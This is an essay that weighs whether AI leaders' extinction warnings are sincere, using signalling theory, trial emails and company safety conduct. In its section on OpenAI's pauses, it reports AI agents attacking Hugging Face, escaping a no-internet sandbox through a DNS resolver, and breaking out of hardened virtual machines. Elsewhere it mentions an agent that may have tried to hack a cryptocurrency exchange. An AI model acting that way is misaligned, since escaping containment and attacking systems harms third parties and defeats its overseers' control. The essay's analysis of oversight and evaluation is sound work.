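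Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Nvidia earns money when other companies build data centres. If AI improved more slowly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building and collect the profits from the data centres they already had. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use a slowdown to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

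There was other bad news that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel as fighting in the Middle East intensified, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. These are good reasons for shares to fall generally, but they don't easily explain why chipmakers fell while some of their largest customers rose. The talk of a slowdown probably caused much of that difference, though it is impossible to say how much of Nvidia's 3.3% fall it caused.

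Investors seem to have reacted to the prospect of less spending on AI, not to the prospect of extinction, which Hubinger had raised six days earlier. The risk of extinction might hardly affect a share price even if investors believed in it. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. A 10% chance of extinction reduces its expected value to $90 billion. But the same danger reduces the value of every other company too, and investors who sold in time wouldn't survive to benefit. If the warning also persuades investors that AI is powerful enough to raise the company's profits by 20%, the expected value becomes 0.9 × $120 billion, or $108 billion, so the company gains from the warning even though investors fully believe it.

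A promise to slow down doesn't have this advantage, because it threatens profits if everyone survives. Luria doubted that the promise was real because no company had announced a halt to training. Until they did, he said, "they're not actually slowing down". SoftBank's 13% fall suggests that other investors took the possibility of a slowdown more seriously, though SoftBank owns much besides its stake in OpenAI.

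Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The closing price was 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Five days later the shares fell sharply in a wider sell-off, which CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) linked to doubts about the AI boom.

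The sale shows that a company can warn of extinction and still attract more money than any company before it, but it isn't evidence that the warnings helped. Anthropic's revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year, and investors would have wanted a share of that growth even if the company had never mentioned danger.

### Companies that play the danger down

The heads of the largest technology companies have usually played down the risk of extinction, though we might expect most people who profit from AI to encourage such talk if it were good for business. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", meaning AI with general abilities like a person's. In 2018 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and five years later he said AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy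 them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, praised AI's benefits in his 2024 letter to shareholders without mentioning extinction. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

Google is a partial exception. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2023 that people might at some point lose control of AI, but unlike Amodei, he has not made this a theme.

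Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had as much reason as anyone to make AI sound powerful. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic. Their leaders apparently thought they could promote AI just by promising prosperity. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg even invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were putting the world at risk. He seems to have already regarded talk of extinction as bad for business.

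The comparison counts against the idea that warnings help AI companies in general. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have different needs. Microsoft and Amazon already have large businesses that regulators could damage, and they don't have to convince anyone that they will matter in ten years. A young company that loses money must persuade investors that its product will change the world, so a warning might help it while harming an established company.

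Other specialist companies would be a fairer comparison. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, has dismissed talk of AGI as almost religious, and his company has still raised billions. It has raised far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is also European and its models have been less capable, so the difference is weak evidence about whether warnings attract investment.

Altman's record offers another comparison because his message changed while his company stayed the same. Despite his 2015 warning, by November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. The following month OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, at the time one of the largest private investments ever. Investors could already see ChatGPT's success, so they did not need warnings of danger to persuade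 them to invest.

Fear may have been more useful at the beginning, when OpenAI had no product. Warning of danger did raise money then, from Musk, who already feared what Google might build and gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years.

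## How can an outsider tell sincere concern from convenient talk?

*Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) puts Elon Musk's early donations to OpenAI at about $38 million. The donations are better evidence than any of his speeches that he feared what Google might build, because he gave up nothing by speaking. But statements that require no sacrifice can still be informative, and expensive gestures can mislead people.

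### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that listeners can still learn from cheap talk, but that they learn less the more the speaker's interests differ from their own.

Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and the public considers every level equally likely. A company knows the true level. The public wants its alarm to match the danger, but the company wants that alarm to be 10 points higher, perhaps because alarm makes its product look important. The public can't trust an exact figure from the company, because a company that expected to be believed would add 10 to the true level.

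A vaguer statement can still be honest. Suppose the company calls the danger "low" when it is below 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, and "high" when it is above. The public responds to each word with the average for that range, which is 15 or 65. A company that knows the danger is exactly 30 and wants 10 points of extra alarm would like a response of 40. That is halfway between 15 and 65, so either word suits it equally well. Below 30 it prefers the response to "low", and above 30 the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. But if the company wanted 25 or more points of extra alarm, there would be no such dividing line, and it would say "high" whatever it knew. The public would then learn nothing from the statement.

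Outsiders disagree about whether AI companies gain or lose by sounding alarmed. If alarm attracts investors, we should discount a warning from Amodei and give more weight to a chief executive's reassurance. If it mainly attracts regulators, we should do the opposite. Both effects seem to exist, and their balance differs between companies, so we can't apply the same correction for bias to all of them.

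### Costly signals

In 1973 another economist, Michael Spence, used the example of hiring to explain how actions can convince people when words can't. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can infer something from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to complete. For less able people, the better job wouldn't be worth the extra effort.

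An expensive act is evidence of sincerity only if it would hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one. A full-page newspaper advertisement about safety costs the same whether or not the company buying it is concerned. Letting outside inspectors look around and publish what they find is much riskier for a company that has been ignoring its own rules.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They call a statement or action costly if the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price for backing down. This is close to Spence's requirement, since people who never meant what they said are the likeliest to back down. They describe four ways to incur such a cost:

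- tying one's own hands with a public promise, such as a commitment to test models
- sinking money at the start, for example into test facilities
- accepting costs that come due in instalments, such as continuing checks on how data centres use their chips
- paying up front for something that can recover its cost over time, such as research into models whose workings people can interpret

Their best-known example is Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar one. In a sentence The Decoder quotes, they praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to have spurred. The example is not clear-cut, because hardly anyone knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic may not have expected to give up much.

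Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Altman reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Futurism describes the quarrel as apparently the main catalyst for his dismissal, though the account comes from unnamed insiders.

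Altman evidently thought it mattered to regulators which company looked more careful. If a reputation for care is that valuable, companies also have a reason to fake it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists how easily a signal can be faked among the main questions to ask about it, and adds that a signal's meaning can shift as incentives change. Once customers and officials reward companies for delaying models, a company that delays a model because it is short of chips can say it did so out of caution.

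### How much should a warning change our minds?

A public warning can be weaker evidence of sincere concern than an act that goes against a leader's own interests. In an invented example, 100 of 200 leaders sincerely fear AI and 100 don't. If 80 of the sincere leaders and 60 of the others would warn the public, then 80 of the 140 who warn are sincere, or 57%. If 30 of the sincere leaders and 5 of the others would act against their own interests, then 30 of the 35 who do so are sincere, or 86%.

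| What the leader does | Share of sincere leaders | Share of insincere leaders | Chance that the leader is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns publicly | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Gives no warning | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Takes a costly step | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Takes no costly step | 70% | 95% | 42% |

If we start with a 50% chance that a leader is sincere, hearing a warning barely changes it. Repeated warnings add little, because an insincere leader who has given one such speech will readily give ten. With these numbers, a leader's silence is more informative than a warning. If a leader never acts against their own interests, that is only weak evidence of insincerity, because most sincere leaders don't either.

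Someone more suspicious might start with a 20% chance that the leader is sincere. The warning would raise that to 25% and the costly step to 60%. People who start with very different estimates can therefore respond sensibly to the same evidence and still disagree.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of insincere leaders would take the step. If the step also brings good publicity, more of them will take it. If 20% did, seeing a leader take the step would raise the chance that the leader is sincere from 50% to only 60%. People argued over roughly this point when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which cost it some sales but brought it a great deal of attention.

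### Four tests

An outsider can look for situations in which an insincere leader would be unlikely to talk or act like a sincere one. Four questions are useful:

1. Did the leader express the fear before having a product to sell?
2. Does the leader express it in private?
3. Does the leader express it when doing so hurts?
4. Has the leader's conduct changed because of it?

Early statements and private messages are the easiest to check, because campaigners and courts have collected many of them.

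### What they said before they had products

In June 2011, the year after Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, an interviewer asked him how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Taking the question to mean within a year of something like human-level AI, Legg said he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." ControlAI, a campaign group, has collected this remark along with many others. It makes a poor sales pitch, because the range is so wide and Legg admits he doesn't know. He may still have had a commercial motive, since young companies need investors long before they have customers.

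Altman published his warning about superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. That summer, in another remark that ControlAI has collected, he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build some great companies first. He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. The joke suggests that he already felt little conflict between his fear of AI and his ambition.

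When Musk gave his warning in 2014, he had invested in DeepMind but had no AI company of his own, and he wanted governments to consider regulating the technology. In Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he also recalls meeting President Obama in 2015 because "I really just wanted to warn him about AI". He was a litigant describing his own good intentions when he said this, but his 2014 speech is on record.

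These statements make it very unlikely that the three men invented the fear to sell chatbots. David Krueger, in the testimony on openparliament.ca, goes further and calls the idea of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because researchers have had these concerns for decades. He allows that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But the idea's age is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people can take up an old idea when it becomes useful to them. The dates when these leaders took it up are more convincing.

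Early beliefs may not last. Altman sounded much less worried by November 2023. But in October 2025, when asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to human existence, he answered "Yes", according to ControlAI. Either his opinion changed twice or his answers depend on the setting, and we can't tell which from what he said in 2015.

The test is also unfair to people who change their minds for good reasons. Geoffrey Hinton said in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or longer, and that he no longer did. He began warning the public late, but that doesn't make him insincere.

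### What they wrote in private

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the lawsuit made years of private messages public. In June 2015 Altman wrote to him that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the lab they were planning. In November he told Musk that the lab's rules would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". These messages match what Altman was saying in public, but he was trying to recruit Musk, who already feared AI, so he had a strong reason to stress safety. In the June email he also planned to delay a public letter about regulation until the lab was under way, and suggested wording to connect the letter to the lab.

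OpenAI's founders gave different reasons for openness in private than in public. Publicly, OpenAI said it shared its research to spread the benefits of AI. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote to the others that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." If the founders had also talked about extinction just to attract recruits, we might expect to find a similar email about it.

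In January 2018, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in an email to Elon Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." OpenAI (2024) later published the email to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. To keep the moral high ground, Brockman thought OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into controlling AI, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He evidently saw a reputation for caution as useful and the danger as real. But he was writing to a wealthy donor whose support OpenAI was about to lose, so he had a reason to sound principled.

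Brockman's personal notes are better evidence of his thinking, because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He and Sutskever were then proposing a company in which each would hold 11% and Musk a bare majority, according to Local News Matters. In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that if it became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI set up its profit-making arm sixteen months later. Brockman testified at the trial that his stake was by then worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

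Before the trial, Roytburg considered these notes the most damaging evidence that OpenAI had misled Musk. They are damaging on money and the promise to remain a nonprofit, but they don't suggest that Brockman thought the danger was imaginary. A message that did would have helped Musk's lawyers show that OpenAI had deceived him from the start, so the lack of one in the best-known evidence is mildly reassuring about the founders' sincerity. It is only mildly so because each side chose the messages that suited it, and because the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the lawyers early on to keep to the charity claims. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to SecurityWeek.

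In February 2023, when Altman complained that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt, Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He started xAI, a competitor, the following month. He expressed the fear in private, as the test requires, but he also used it to excuse his attacks on a company he was about to compete with.

The trial didn't settle who was sincere, because the jury did not rule on the merits. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The judge dismissed the case, and PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. Earlier, when Musk's lawyer told the judge that the risks of extinction were real, she replied, "I believe you may believe that" (NTD, *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*).

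### Beliefs that suit the people who hold them

An AI leader can sincerely believe something partly because it is convenient, though critics and defenders tend to argue about whether leaders are sincere or cynical. Leaders can come to hold such beliefs without deciding to deceive themselves, because people look harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments than in welcome ones and put off questions whose answers might harm their interests.

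In September 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman were about to accept Musk's terms for a for-profit company, they wrote to him and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk about who would control the technology because they had thought "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They also admitted that the idea of succeeding had seemed so hubristic that they hadn't seriously considered the consequences. They don't seem to have doubted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but money had affected which dangers they thought about.

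Ideas about who should control AI are especially open to this kind of influence. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. The next year he proposed terms under which he would "unequivocally have initial control" of OpenAI's new company, though he said this would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman replied that Musk feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, but that his own terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. By the time of the trial, Musk's and Altman's camps were each accusing the other man of seeking control. All of these fears may have been sincere, but nobody seems to have feared his own control as much as a rival's.

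Altman's defence of the for-profit structure raises the same difficulty. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports his testimony that the structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He may well be right, since the computing was extremely expensive, but someone who wanted to run a very large company would also find this easy to believe. His co-founders were unsure of his motives too. In the September 2017 email, they asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and said that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. If people who worked with him every day couldn't tell, outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from interviews.

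Bengio's motivated reasoning led him to play down the danger, but self-interest can also make people more afraid, because believing that their work could end or save the world makes their job seem very important.

The earlier example changes if we allow for such people. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be an unbiased believer, a motivated believer or a cynic. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 80% of both kinds of believer would express the fear in a private message, but only 10% of cynics would. After we read such a message, the chance that the leader is a cynic is only about 6%, while the chance of each kind of believer is about 47%. Private messages can help expose a liar, but they don't help us tell an unbiased believer from someone who has talked themselves into a convenient belief.

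Sacrifices better separate unbiased believers from motivated ones, because a motivated believer will often find a reason why a particular sacrifice is unnecessary. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be an unbiased believer, a motivated believer or a cynic, and that 30% of unbiased believers would make the sacrifice, against 10% of motivated believers and 5% of cynics. The chance that a leader who makes it is an unbiased believer is then two thirds, up from one third. It helps if the leader promises the sacrifice before knowing how much they will have to give up, and if someone else decides when the promise applies. Otherwise the leader can sincerely conclude, when the time comes, that this case is different.

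## Have the companies acted on their stated fears?

In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy on how it would respond as its models gained dangerous abilities. OpenAI promised that if a model reached the "Critical" threshold, the company would pause development until it had worked out further protections. In August 2026 it had to decide whether to keep this promise.

### OpenAI's pauses

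OpenAI had already stopped some work after 20 July, when it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued.

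On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability.

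The costs are hard to estimate. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports outside experts' estimate that investigating the July attack used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. Anthropic's computing bill averaged about $60 million a day in the second quarter, so for a company of that size even the higher figure is about six hours' worth. The new monitoring is a lasting expense, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Lost time probably cost more, since OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. But the delay to Astra was short. By 1 September OpenAI planned to release it soon, with the strongest hacking features limited to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026).

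On 20 September another agent, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It moved the work to offline environments and had its own strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found, among other things, ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

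If the 11-day figure is right, OpenAI had already stopped training when Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that competition did not prevent the company from slowing down. OpenAI published its account of the escape two days later. A defender can point out that OpenAI stopped training before the public knew about the escape. A critic can reply that Altman was asking governments for fast, accurate incident reporting before his company had told the public about its own latest incident.

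Neither pause is strong evidence of fear of extinction. A company whose software has just broken into other companies' systems has to worry about lawyers, customers and senators, so it would probably pause regardless of what its leaders thought about superintelligence. The Astra slowdown is better evidence, because that model had not attacked anyone and OpenAI acted on a suspicion it could have kept to itself. But OpenAI also decided when the threshold applied and when work could restart, and it quickly presented the delay as proof that it was "pacing model development".

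### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September, Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic's training process as well as its finished models. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, as Berkowitz reported. Both companies have started giving evaluators access, but Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to doing what it promised.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the nonprofit Joe Benton joined when he left Anthropic, had begun work. Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them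 to remove sensitive details.

METR's first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research would make the race worse, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same one. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

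In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. The confidential version hedged more, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There Anthropic gave a best guess of slightly under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might be above 2. The evaluators at METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but a company that wants to say it is still below 2 has a reason to care about it, and outsiders could not have spotted it from the public report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought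 they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A month before the work began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR, while a bank cannot do this to its regulator. He is right about that, but his conclusion that the arrangement is no meaningful check looks too strong now that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

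OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, two months after Altman's promise:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
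| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI deserves credit for including Transluce among its evaluators, since Transluce had embarrassed the company in September by reporting evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilot exists but says it does not meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a separate agreement in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and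 doesn't mention what Altman said on 12 September.

Apollo, for instance, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may explain these limits publicly, which at least lets readers discount the results. Apollo had set a higher standard in September, when its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. OpenAI has not yet kept its promise, but it may widen the access after the pilot, so it is too early to call the promise broken.

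### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic faced much more serious consequences for refusing some military uses of its models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

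The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, which is small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The supply-chain designation was the greater threat because it could deter other customers, especially those that also sell to the military. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. An appeals panel let the label stand in September, though its judges disagreed, and Anthropic has requested a new hearing before all of that court's judges.

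Anthropic refused even though the Pentagon had threatened these measures in advance, so it knew roughly what it was risking. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, so a competitor was ready to take the business. Critics can answer that Anthropic had been happy to work for the military and intelligence agencies until then, and that the quarrel was great publicity. Claude went to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend. But it seems unlikely that a company would provoke a federal ban to gain app downloads.

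The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, though, and people can object to either without believing in superintelligence. Amodei did raise safety in his argument about weapons, saying that current models were not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious loss for a principle, but we can infer little from it about whether they expect AI to cause extinction.

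### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. The promise was unusually precise, and it involved the resource AI companies are least willing to give up.

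The promise was also smaller than it sounded. The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if its total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how much it would provide each year, so it could postpone most of it.

In May 2024, less than a year after the team was formed, Sutskever and Leike both left and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI's defenders can say that other teams took over the research and that the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI has not published records that would let anyone check. Kokotajlo, the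 researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, later estimated that the number of staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

This is the clearest case of a company failing to make a sacrifice it had announced. OpenAI's leaders may still have believed in the danger but judged, each time the company allocated chips, that a product needed them more urgently.

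### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its abilities are. As Anthropic (2025) described it, the company would add protections whenever a model reached certain thresholds, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Originally the policy also required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Later versions loosened that requirement:

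| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause training if safeguards fell behind | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | To have the required safeguards at each threshold, or pause | If a rival passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | To publish regular risk reports and safety goals, and to consider delay if it led the race and the danger was significant | If it was not in the lead |

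In 2023 Anthropic expected to keep its promise unless something extraordinary happened. By 2026 it had widened the exception so that a careless competitor, which it had always expected to have, was enough to release it from the promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if others raced ahead.

Kaplan may be right, and the new policy has advantages. Saying openly that you will not pause alone is more honest than leaving in place a promise you expect to break. The risk reports also gave METR something to check. But the original promise was valuable because it bound Anthropic before anyone knew how much it would lose by pausing. Anthropic dropped the promise when its revenue was growing very fast and a pause would have been extremely expensive, which is when we would expect a motivated believer to conclude that the promise had been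 a mistake.

Anthropic's position has kept changing. In June 2026 it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. In September, Amodei made an unconditional promise at the UN to slow down as much as necessary. It sounds like the 2023 promise, but it lacks thresholds that an outsider could use to tell when Anthropic had broken it.

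OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company adopts such an exception, a release by the least careful one can allow all the others to relax their requirements.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's leaders have promised less than Amodei has, so they have had fewer promises to break. In May 2024, Google joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in promising to assess the severe risks of their models and to be open about how they did so. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, to the public but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise, which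 seems fair, because the public could already use the model. A month before that release, Google had also voluntarily dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic went to court over a similar position a year later.

The contrast between words and conduct is greatest at xAI. Musk founded the company in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. The two acts are consistent if he thought a careful newcomer would make the race safer, but xAI has not been especially careful. It signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft safety policy in February 2025, but missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it produced in August. In July it released Grok 4 without a report on safety testing. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called this reckless. xAI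 published a report the following month.

### Spending and grades

Companies don't publish how much of their staff time and computing power goes to safety, so outsiders can't compare them directly. The available figures, such as OpenAI's 20% for monitoring or Kokotajlo's count of colleagues, each cover only part of that work, and different people measured them for different purposes. Even if companies published full figures, they would disagree about what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could record the cost under safety or product development.

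Outside groups have graded the companies' safety practices. For its winter 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked eight independent experts to grade companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for existential safety, and the scores run from 0 to 4.3. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies in July 2025 on how well they identify, analyse and manage risks.

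| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | 20% |
| xAI | D (1.17) | 18% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | 22% |

The Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's ratings both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about whether Meta does better than xAI, and SaferAI places Meta above Google DeepMind. No company scored higher than a D for existential safety, the part of the institute's index closest to the fears that executives describe. The institute is hardly neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and it probably sets a higher standard than most people would. Both gradings also rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Both predate the pauses, the evaluators and the weaker Responsible Scaling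 Policy of 2026.

The companies that warn more tend to rank higher, as we would expect if their warnings were sincere. But even those that warn most fall far short of what the graders think the danger requires.

### How the cases compare

The last column shows how strong each case is as evidence that a company's leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe. Whether they behaved well is a broader question.

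| Case | Cost borne | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training after its agents escape | Two weeks, then 11 days, of some frontier training; $4–15 million of computing to investigate the first attack | Weak, because most companies would have stopped |
| OpenAI slows Astra | A delay of some weeks and restricted sales of its hacking features | Moderate, because it followed an earlier promise, though OpenAI judged its own case |
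| Anthropic admits METR | Little money, but a risk of published criticism, which followed | Moderate, and limited by the redactions |
| OpenAI's evaluator pilot | Little money and less exposure than Altman promised | Weak so far |
| Anthropic refuses some military uses | A contract worth up to $200 million, a federal ban and a long court case | Strong on acting from principle, weak on fear of extinction |
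| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Apparently far less than promised | Moderate evidence against |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | None, and it avoided a possibly enormous one | Moderate evidence against, softened by its openness about the change |
| Google DeepMind's late safety report | None | Weak evidence against |
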